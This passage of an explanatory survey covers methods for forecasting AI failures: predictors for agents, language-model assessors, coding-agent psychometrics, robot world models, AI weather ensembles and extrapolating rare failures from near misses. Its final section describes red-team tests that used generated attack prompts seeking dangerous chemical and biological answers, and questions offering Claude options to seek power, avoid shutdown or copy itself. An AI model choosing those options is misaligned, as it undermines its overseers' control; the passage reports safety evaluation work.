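The weighted estimate is still right on average if the tests can reach every failing start, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose 1% of the tracks in the example have tunnels (leaving 89% plain), and the finished car fails on the tunnel tracks 10% of the time. Earlier versions never failed there, so the predictor predicts a failure probability of 1 in 100 million for these tracks. The true failure rate across all tracks is then about 0.21%.

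Under the square-root rule, a test of 1,000 episodes will almost never include a tunnel. About 199 times out of 200, it contains no tunnel failure, and the estimate is around 0.11%, half the true rate. In the remaining case, one tunnel failure has a weight of 189 and adds 19 percentage points to the estimate. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs the test once. Random testing would do better because 1,000 random episodes include about ten tunnels and usually at least one tunnel failure.

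Two safeguards reduce this risk. The humanoid predictor compares each new pose with the 32 most similar recorded poses and gives a higher probability of failure when none of them is close. A tester can also run random tests in parallel and rely on those if they reveal several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

The assumption seems to have held in both simulations. Uesato and colleagues ran millions of random episodes to measure the true failure rates, and the weighted estimates came close to those rates much sooner than random testing did. If the predictor had badly underrated a common type of failure, the estimates would have been much noisier. But the weaker agents were earlier copies of the same network, trained on the same task, which is the most favourable case for the assumption.

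### Assessors for language models

The counterpart for language models is an assessor, a separate model that learns from test results to predict whether a system will succeed on a given task. *Beyond the high score* (2025) defines an assessor as an estimate of the probability of each possible score, given the system and the task. Where answers are either right or wrong, the assessor gives a single probability of success before the system answers. The paper also warns that what an assessor learns depends on which tasks the system was tested on.

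An assessor needs a description of the task. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) provides 18 scales for this, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual a question is. Each runs from 0 to "5 or more". GPT-4o graded 16,108 test questions on every scale, and its grades agreed well with those of five human raters.

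A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of the set right. It got 13.3% right on a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and 5.

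The 2025 preprint of the same study compares three kinds of assessor, trained separately for each of 15 language models. The first uses only the 18 demand levels and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. The second uses an average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The third is a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

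The first figure in each cell is discrimination, and the figure in brackets is the calibration error in percentage points. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Test questions | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
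| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

The fine-tuned model performed as well as the demand-level assessor on familiar tasks but worse on new benchmarks (whole sets of test questions kept out of training). It took 300 hours to train on one graphics processor, while the demand-level assessor took four seconds on a laptop chip. When the assessor used word embeddings, its discrimination for GPT-4o fell to 0.40 on new benchmarks, so it tended to rank failures above successes. It had probably learned which words were associated with hard benchmarks, and those associations reversed on the new ones.

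Part of the demand levels' success comes from the format of the questions. For instance, multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck. An assessor given only how unusual a question was, how long it would take and how hard it was to guess still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Differences in format don't help predict failures when users ask only open-ended questions, so discrimination in actual use could be lower than in the table.

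### Coding agents and their tasks

Coding agents work on a task over many steps, and running one on a whole benchmark is expensive. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the cost averages $350 to $500. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to predict the outcome of each task with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives every agent an ability a and every task a difficulty d:

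probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))

An agent with ability 1 has an 88% chance on a task of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Ge and colleagues split the agent's ability into a number for the language model plus a number for the scaffold (the tools and instructions around the model). This let them estimate the ability of a new pairing from results for its two parts. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions for new pairings had a discrimination of 0.93, compared with 0.85 when the prediction was how often other agents had solved each task.

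Reaching 0.85 requires no knowledge of the new pairing, so agents must tend to fail on the same tasks. However, the data already included results for the same language model with another scaffold, which makes this a mild test of whether failures carry over.

The difficulty of a new task has to be estimated from a description of the task. Ge and colleagues tried embeddings from a language model, and rubric scores, for which a language model grades each task on 15 criteria such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. The table shows discrimination on the benchmarks SWE-bench Pro and GSO. GSO tests whether agents can make programs faster.

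| Task description | Pro, some tasks new | GSO, some tasks new | Pro, all tasks new | GSO, all tasks new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average success only) | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Rubric scores | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Combining rubric scores with embeddings helped when the predictor had seen other tasks from the same benchmark. On a new benchmark, the combination did worse than rubric scores alone, which suggests that some of what the predictor learned from the embeddings was specific to the training benchmarks.

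Hand-made features transferred better in both studies. Their advantage was 0.27 over simple word embeddings, 0.06 over the fine-tuned model, and only 0.02 to 0.03 over the embeddings used by Ge and colleagues, so much of the largest gap is probably due to the crudeness of the word embeddings. The two studies' discrimination figures are not directly comparable, because Ge and colleagues pool strong and weak agents, and even a predictor that uses no information about the task scores above chance on such a pool.

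An operator would have less information than these predictors did. The rubric graders could read the reference solution and the tests used for marking, which exist for a benchmark but not for a customer's new request. When the graders saw only the problem statement, discrimination fell on familiar benchmarks, from 0.85 to 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.77 to 0.71 on GSO.

### Asking the model before it starts

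Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to ask the model to estimate its own chance of success. This differs from asking for its confidence in a finished answer because the model has no answer to inspect yet. *Blind Spots* (2026), for example, gives each model only the instructions for a computer task, asks it for five separate probabilities, and uses their average as its forecast.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at ranking tasks by their likelihood of success. Newer and larger models did not generally forecast better. The exception was Anthropic's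 Claude family, in which more capable models were less overconfident and apparently better at ranking tasks.

In the next experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row and could decline any of them. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting offers nearly as often as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose.

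Sonnet made more money during the experiment because it became more selective, not because it got better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model gets 100 offers, can solve 50 of them, and earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts all of them, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about, and 32 of those are solvable, it makes a profit of $14. The model ranks the offers the same way in both cases, but it gains nothing from this ranking if it is too overconfident to decline any.

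The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, so they decided poorly because those probabilities were too high. An operator could correct for this by setting the cut-off from past results instead of taking a stated "80%" literally. This correction can fix calibration but not discrimination. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that newer models were better calibrated, but that discrimination had stagnated or got worse on GAIA, a set of open-ended web tasks.

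The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. In *RPRA* (2026), models predicted how another language model would grade their answers. Reasoning models were often better at this, and smaller models typically did no better than guessing. Barkan and colleagues found no advantage for reasoning models on 499 longer software tasks. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement, because accuracy in *RPRA* varied greatly between datasets.

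In *RPRA*, giving a model a "report card" of its past results improved its predictions, especially for small models. This makes self-prediction more like using an assessor, because the forecast draws on a record of failures as well as the model's own estimate from the task. But the record has to come from similar tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance varied widely even between tasks built from the same dataset, and that asking a model to rate its skill from a task description was comparatively unreliable.

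### When a new generation fails differently

A new language model may differ from its predecessor far more than a finished humanoid agent differs from its earlier copies. Suppose half of a company's questions involve arithmetic and half obscure facts. The old model fails on 40% of the arithmetic questions and 10% of the factual ones. The new model can use a calculator and fails on 2% of the arithmetic questions, but still on 10% of the factual ones.

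An assessor trained on the old model rates arithmetic as riskier. Its discrimination is 0.70 for the old model but 0.32 for the new one, well below chance. The new model is better overall and no worse on either kind of question, but an operator who used the old assessor to send risky questions to a person would now send the wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues found something similar with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models kept succeeding on questions with very high demands for identifying relevant information, where other models levelled off, so a predictor based on the older models' failures would be too pessimistic about such questions. Reasoning models were also harder to predict on new benchmarks, even for assessors trained on their own results. Discrimination with demand levels fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks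 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the general decline partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the shortage is probably worse now.

Nobody has to grade the questions again when a new model arrives, because a question's demand level for logical reasoning stays the same whichever model answers it. By contrast, difficulties estimated from a group of models can quickly become outdated as the group changes. But the link between demand and failure still has to be estimated from the new model's own results. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues tested the hardest case, training only on older models to predict the failures of a new one that has no results. Ge and colleagues exclude unseen models because their method has no ability number for them.

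Older models' results are most useful when the new model has few of its own. Zhou and colleagues trained one assessor on all 15 models, and it did about as well as assessors trained on each model separately, which already had more than 16,000 results each. For new pairings of a known model and scaffold, Ge and colleagues predicted ability in advance as accurately as an estimate from about 10 randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the advance prediction made little difference.

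The operator can also use those 40 tasks to check the old predictor. If the new model fails mostly on tasks that the predictor rated as risky, the operator can reasonably keep using the predictor while more results come in. If it fails mostly on tasks rated as safe, the operator should go back to random testing until there are enough new failures to train another predictor. This check works only if the new model fails often enough for failures to appear in a small test. If a model fails once in 100,000 tasks, 40 tasks are too few to show which failures remain, so the operator has to rely on the old failures or extrapolate from near-failures.

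## Simulating possible futures: robots and generative weather models

An operator with few past failures to learn from can still forecast how a run will go by simulating it. This requires a world model, a program that predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The agent's policy chooses actions in the simulation as it would in the real world. Because chance events differ from run to run, the operator simulates the run many times and counts how often the agent reaches its target.

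Suppose a delivery robot breaks down if it hits more than two craters, and it hits two or fewer in 870 of 1,000 simulated runs. The forecast is an 87% chance of success, give or take about 2 percentage points of sampling error. More runs would shrink the sampling error, but they wouldn't correct the error from a world model that contains too few craters.

### Confidence that a robot will reach its target

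*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) uses a version of this called generalised outcome assessment. The method compares simulated outcomes with a target, such as a limit on the number of craters hit, and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 or a label such as "likely".

In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) list five things a robot should report about itself, two of which are outcome assessment and the quality of its world model, on which the simulated outcomes depend. They worked out how to compute outcome assessment and the quality of the robot's planning algorithm, but left the other three, including model quality, largely to future work. A robot can therefore report high confidence without any warning that its world model is poor.

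A forecast made before departure also goes out of date if the surroundings change. Conlon and colleagues therefore repeat the assessment during the run, but only when the robot sees something its world model considered unlikely:

1. Before the run, simulate the task many times and store the predicted distribution of what the robot will observe at each step.
2. At each step, compute the surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one.
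3. If the index is at or below a threshold, here 0.05, simulate the rest of the task from the current state and report a new confidence. Otherwise carry on.

Suppose the world model gives a 60% chance of seeing no craters at this step, 30% for one, 8% for two and 2% for three. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 and the robot does not reassess. If it sees two, the index is 0.02 and it reassesses. Some reassessments will be due to chance, but they only use computing time.

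Conlon and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a 50 by 50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust made its movements erratic. It hadn't learned to avoid these obstacles because it had trained without them, but it could choose the goal with the highest confidence. The robot made 100 delivery attempts with each method in each setting. When the obstacles stayed in place, assessing confidence once at the start worked as well as the event-triggered version. When they moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge, it made significantly more deliveries with the event-triggered version than with a single assessment or a random choice of goal. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished.

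This was a favourable test because the world model used exactly the same movement rules as the environment. Only its map was wrong, and the robot could correct that by looking. A worn wheel would be harder to deal with because the trigger monitored only craters and dust, so it could miss the fault, and a new simulation would still model a healthy wheel. Conlon and colleagues didn't check calibration, so it is unclear whether a robot with a confidence of 0.8 succeeds 80% of the time.

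### How errors grow over a long run

A simulated run can go wrong because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the world model is inaccurate (epistemic uncertainty). The two kinds of uncertainty grow at different rates over the run. Suppose a robot moves about 1 metre per step, with random slips that have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The world model's estimate of the robot's average speed is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres per step. The table shows the resulting uncertainty about the robot's position.

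| Steps | From random slips | From the speed estimate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.02 m | 0.10 m |
| 25 | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.71 m |
| 100 | 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 2.24 m |

Random slips partly cancel out, so their effect grows with the square root of the number of steps. A wrong speed shifts the forecast in the same direction at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 100 steps, the speed error has the larger effect, although it started out five times smaller.

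A simulator should therefore draw one plausible speed for each run and a new slip at every step. If it also draws a new speed at every step, the speed errors cancel out like the slips, and the combined uncertainty after 100 steps appears to be 1.02 metres, less than half the correct figure.

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) found in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* that the two sources can also interact. In their simulation of an arm pushing a ball, a small difference in the arm's movement can decide whether it hits the ball, so the possible futures split into separate groups instead of forming a bell curve. They trained an ensemble of networks to predict whole runs, then trained a generative model on the differences between the real runs and the predictions of randomly chosen ensemble members. To simulate a run, they added a generated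 difference to an ensemble member's prediction. They aimed to avoid counting the networks' own errors a second time as randomness in the world.

They compared forecasts of whether the arm would get the ball to a target in time and whether a drone carrying an unknown weight would reach its destination in time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

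| Method | Arm | Arm, little training data | Drone | Drone, little training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble plus generative model | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.190 | 0.245 |
| Generative model alone | 0.391 | 0.439 | 0.272 | 0.327 |
| Bell curve at each step | 0.416 | 0.539 | 0.712 | 0.782 |

The combined method was clearly the best, and both alternatives did worse than always predicting 50%. For the drone with little training data, however, even the combined method barely beat that baseline. Each figure comes from 250 simulated scenarios.

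### Weather models that sample possible futures

A weather model is like a robot's world model without the actions. Traditional models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Small errors in the starting conditions can grow into large ones, so weather centres run an ensemble, which here means many forecasts made with the same model from slightly different starting states. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 such forecasts, and its physics-based ensemble is the usual benchmark.

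The first AI weather models mostly gave a single forecast, trained to minimise squared error. The best forecast by that measure is the average of the possible futures. If there is a 30% chance of 41 degrees tomorrow and a 70% chance of 35, the best forecast is 36.8 degrees, which gives no sign of a possible heatwave.

Google DeepMind's GenCast instead samples individual futures. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, used diffusion, a technique also common in image generators:

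1. Start with the two most recent states of the global atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and a field of random noise.
2. Have a neural network refine the noise in several passes, guided by those two states, until it becomes a plausible change in the weather.
3. Add the change to the current state to get the weather 12 hours later.
4. Repeat with new noise until the forecast covers 15 days, which takes 30 steps.

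Repeating the whole procedure with different noise gives another possible future. GenCast was trained on 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. In a test on 2019 weather, it was significantly more accurate than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

Its successor, WeatherNext 2, handles the two types of uncertainty separately. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four networks from different random starts to represent epistemic uncertainty. To represent aleatoric uncertainty, they fed 32 new random numbers into a network at each step, which changed how it processed the whole globe. Each simulated future uses the same network throughout, just as each run of the robot simulation should keep one speed.

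Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric here depends on the model. The weather data leave out fine detail, so two atmospheres that give the network identical inputs can develop differently.

WeatherNext 2 had a lower average error score than GenCast on 99.9% of targets in 2023, averaging 6.5% lower, and produced a 15-day forecast eight times as fast. During development, Alet and colleagues noticed on 2022 data that one of the four networks sometimes produced unstable forecasts, and they replaced it. The faulty network would otherwise have produced a quarter of all the simulated futures.

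ECMWF put its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into daily use alongside the physics model on 1 July 2025. It adds random noise within a single network, and 50 of its 51 forecasts also start from altered initial conditions. Because the ensemble doesn't use separately trained networks, the learned noise has to represent any uncertainty about the network itself. The second version replaced the first on 12 May 2026 and makes 15-day forecasts four times a day, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*. In December 2026, ECMWF announced an experimental model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

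### Checking the spread and scoring the forecast

If an ensemble is well calibrated, its members should differ from one another about as much as the truth differs from their average. The spread check divides the first quantity by the second:

spread ratio = (typical standard deviation of the members) ÷ (root mean square error of their average)

A ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence, and a ratio above 1 means the ensemble is too cautious. (Small ensembles need a correction, which is about 1% for 50 members.)

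The ratio doesn't measure accuracy. An ensemble drawn at random from past July days would have a ratio near 1 for July in a stable climate, but it would say nothing about tomorrow in particular. Forecasters therefore also use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For members x₁ to x_M and an observed value y:

CRPS = (1/M) × the sum of |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) × the sum of |xⱼ − xₖ| over all j and k

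The first part is the members' average distance from the truth. The second gives credit for spread, because without it an ensemble would do best by placing every member at the same value. Lower scores are better, and for a single forecast the CRPS is simply the absolute error. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by reporting the true probabilities. (Many studies use a slightly different second term so that ensembles of different sizes can be compared fairly.)

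Suppose four ensembles of three members each make the same forecast every day for five days, and the temperatures turn out to be 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 degrees. Each ensemble's mean forecast is 16 degrees, so its root mean square error is 2 degrees.

| Members | Standard deviation | Spread ratio | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 16, 16 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 15, 16, 17 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| 14, 16, 18 | 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
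| 12, 16, 20 | 4 | 2 | 1.42 |

The ensemble with the right spread gets the best score. An ensemble that forecast the warm and cold days separately would score much better still.

Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first version of ECMWF's AI ensemble was up to 25% better than the physics ensemble for conditions above the surface. It was also better for temperature near the ground but worse for wind there. Its spread was too large for a range of variables above the surface. They think this is probably because it used the altered starting conditions of the physics ensemble, and the physics ensemble needs more spread because its errors are larger.

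### Record-breaking heat

Forecasts matter most in extreme weather. Under a simple rule described in the GenCast paper, preparing for an event is worthwhile if its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent. If relief supplies cost a twentieth of the harm they would avert, a city should send them whenever the chance of a dangerous heatwave is above 5%. With an ensemble of 51 forecasts, the city should act when at least three predict a dangerous heatwave. Because the decision depends on a few extreme forecasts, an ensemble that performs well on ordinary days can still be of little use for making it.

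Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any in the 1979–2017 data for that place, month and hour. They also included a version of the physics ensemble whose average and spread they corrected using its errors in 2018 and 2019.

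| Ensemble | CRPS improvement over raw physics, 3 days ahead | Records observed ÷ records forecast, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast (operational version) | 17% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The raw physics ensemble was overconfident, with a spread ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 for short forecasts. All 50 of its members were too low in the forecast made the day before London's record heat of July 2022. Correcting the ensemble using two years of past errors greatly reduced such misses, but the corrected version forecast records too often. Only the AI ensembles forecast about the right number of records.

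*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison which found that AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. Those models gave single forecasts close to the average of the possible futures. Even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low on days chosen afterwards for being extreme, so the result doesn't show that AI models can't predict records.

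Van Velthoven and colleagues' tests of four AI ensembles were also mostly favourable for heat and cold, and less so for wind. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics ensemble on a version of the CRPS that counts only temperatures above the old record. But about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that didn't happen. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is different from predicting a heatwave that does occur. When the researchers scored only the cases with heat records, WeatherNext 2 did 3% worse than the physics ensemble. That comparison is biased, though, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would score well on it.

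The evidence is thinnest for the most extreme heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked at temperatures that beat the old local record for the month by more than two standard deviations of that month's highest temperature, measured across 43 years. Only 28 such cases occurred on their grid in 2022, and some of them may have come from the same heatwave.

The two studies also had opposite results for the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast about eight times too many in these most extreme cases. They used different thresholds and different estimates of the actual weather. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimate, and Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used the reanalysis. In 2022 the operational estimate contained 795,818 record-breaking cases and the reanalysis contained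 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Changing the reference can reverse which model ranks higher. Against weather stations, a more neutral reference, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was still 10% to 19% better than the physics ensemble's, depending on the time of day.

### Why simulation works for weather

The main advantage of weather forecasting is quick feedback. Every 15-day forecast can be checked against the actual weather within 15 days, and ECMWF makes four a day for the whole globe. Weather centres have also shared their ensemble forecasts in a common archive for 20 years, so researchers can compare forecasts for the same days. Developers can quickly see when an ensemble's spread is too narrow and correct it.

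Forecasters also largely agree on how to measure error, even if they disagree about the reference data. And a forecast doesn't change the weather. A heat warning may save lives, but the day will be just as hot, so the outcome still shows whether the forecast was right.

Feedback is much scarcer for rare events, because a year of global forecasts may contain only a handful of independent extreme heatwaves. Old data also understate the frequency of extreme heat, because hot records now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate. The AI ensembles, including a small version of GenCast whose training data ended in 2018, coped with this in 2022. But a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data, so these tests don't show how a model would handle heat unlike anything it was trained on. To test this, Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events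 from the training data and retraining.

A change in the input data can also make a model's forecasts worse. ECMWF's physics system supplies the starting conditions for AIFS ENS. When ECMWF prepared a new version of that system, it tested the existing AI model on the new data and found that the model performed worse, so it had to upgrade both on the same day. Years of good scores would not have protected users from this kind of distribution shift, because those scores came from the old inputs.

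Other generative models have fewer of these advantages.

| | Weather model | Delivery robot's world model | Language model answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is the outcome known? | Within 15 days | At the end of the run | Sometimes never |
| Is there an agreed measure of error? | Yes, but reference data differ | Yes, if the target is clear | Only for some questions |
| Does the output affect what happens? | Hardly at all | Yes, if the robot changes its plan | Yes, if the user acts on it |

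The robot comes closest, but acting on its forecasts removes some of the feedback. If it always avoids goals when its confidence of reaching them is 0.3, nobody finds out whether it would have reached them 30% of the time or 70%. Its operator could sometimes let it try these goals when failure would do little harm, and use the results to check calibration.

A language model can easily generate many answers to the same question, but their spread doesn't mean what it does in a weather ensemble. Developers train and test weather ensembles so that the share of members showing rain matches how often it rains. Training a model to imitate text doesn't guarantee that an answer given in 80% of samples is right 80% of the time. An operator can test this on tasks where answers can be checked, such as code with automatic tests, but the result may not hold for other tasks.

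## Forecasting a language model's worst responses from a small test set

Sampling many answers to one prompt can show how close a language model comes to a particular failure, even when it does not show which answer is right. Near misses matter because a test set is tiny compared with actual use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. A test of 3,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it, and by the 3/n rule, finding no failures in that test would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

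Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that evaluations of leading models still mostly count failures in ordinary samples. One of their examples is the 0.0% failure rate in OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. A learned failure predictor doesn't help when there are no failures to train it on. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from near misses.

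### A straight line through the riskiest prompts

The method has five steps:

1. For each of m test prompts, find p, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Turn p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Sort the scores. Assume that 1 in m + 1 prompts would score at least as high as the highest one, 2 in m + 1 at least as high as the second highest, and so on.
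4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: log(share of prompts that score at least this high) = a × score + b.
5. Extend the line. The riskiest of n prompts in use should be about a 1-in-n prompt, so its forecast score is −(log n + b) ÷ a. Convert that score back into a probability.

(Jones and colleagues print the last formula with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from their line.)

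Suppose a developer tests 999 prompts and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The riskiest prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing the unwanted response, and the tenth riskiest has a 0.001% chance.

| Share of prompts at least this risky | Chance of the unwanted response | Score | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001% | −2.44 | tested |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | −1.93 | tested |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% | −1.42 | forecast |
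| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3% | −0.91 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 22% | −0.40 | forecast |

The double logarithm is easier to understand with powers of ten. The first two probabilities are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so the exponent was multiplied by 0.6 when the prompts became ten times rarer. A straight line means that each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by 0.6 again, giving −1.8, −1.08 and −0.65. The exponent stays negative, so the forecast can approach 100% but never exceed it.

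The line is fitted to only ten points, so changing one can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest test prompt had a 1% chance instead of 0.1%, and the other nine stayed the same, the line would forecast 71% for a million prompts instead of 22%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. If it follows the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share of scores above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. A model's scores are not guaranteed to belong to this type. Jones and colleagues argue for the assumption by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training, then test it by experiment.

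The same line also gives a forecast of how common dangerous prompts are. In the example, about 1 prompt in 32 million would have a better than even chance of producing the unwanted response. The line can also be used to forecast the chance of at least one unwanted response when the model answers each of n prompts once. This chance can be high even if every prompt is nearly safe. For 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the unwanted response, it is 86%.

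### Accuracy on Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. The researchers mostly measured the probability that a model would give one particular harmful sentence, a measurement that takes a single pass through the network. The four models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all now old. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

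The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The first row covers forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, made from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer would usually get a good forecast and occasionally a very inaccurate one, with no way to tell which it was. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

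The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time. For a safety decision, a forecast that is too low is usually a worse mistake than one that is too high.

A single harmful sentence is a poor proxy for harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for the riskiest prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This may be partly because a few hundred samples can't measure very small probabilities, which narrows the range of possible errors.

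They also tried the method on prompts that weren't attacks. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling Claude to be a sales assistant with a particular personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing that option was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no test instructions had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the method had only a small advantage, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

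These tests extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test prompts to 2.5 billion messages requires more than six. Jones and colleagues think the line could be extended that far, but generating enough prompts to check would be prohibitively expensive. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, while real attackers change their prompts in response to the model.

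### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out what the forecast error consists of. Apart from a remainder that is small for many distributions:

forecast − actual highest score = rank noise + curvature − missing kinds

Rank noise arises because the method has to estimate how rare each test prompt is. In the example, it treats the riskiest of 999 prompts as a 1-in-1,000 prompt. The true rarity depends on which prompts happened to be sampled, and its average on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,780. The line therefore tends to rise too steeply, which makes the forecast too high on average. This may be why the forecasts for Claude were too low only a third of the time. A different rule for assigning rarities removes the bias but not the scatter, whose distribution differs between models only in scale.

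The curvature depends on the model. Suppose that beyond the 1-in-1,000 prompt, the exponent in the example is multiplied by 0.4 at each tenfold step instead of 0.6. The riskiest of a million prompts then has a 64% chance of producing the unwanted response, so the forecast of 22% is far too low. If the factor is 0.8, the chance is 3% and the forecast is too high.

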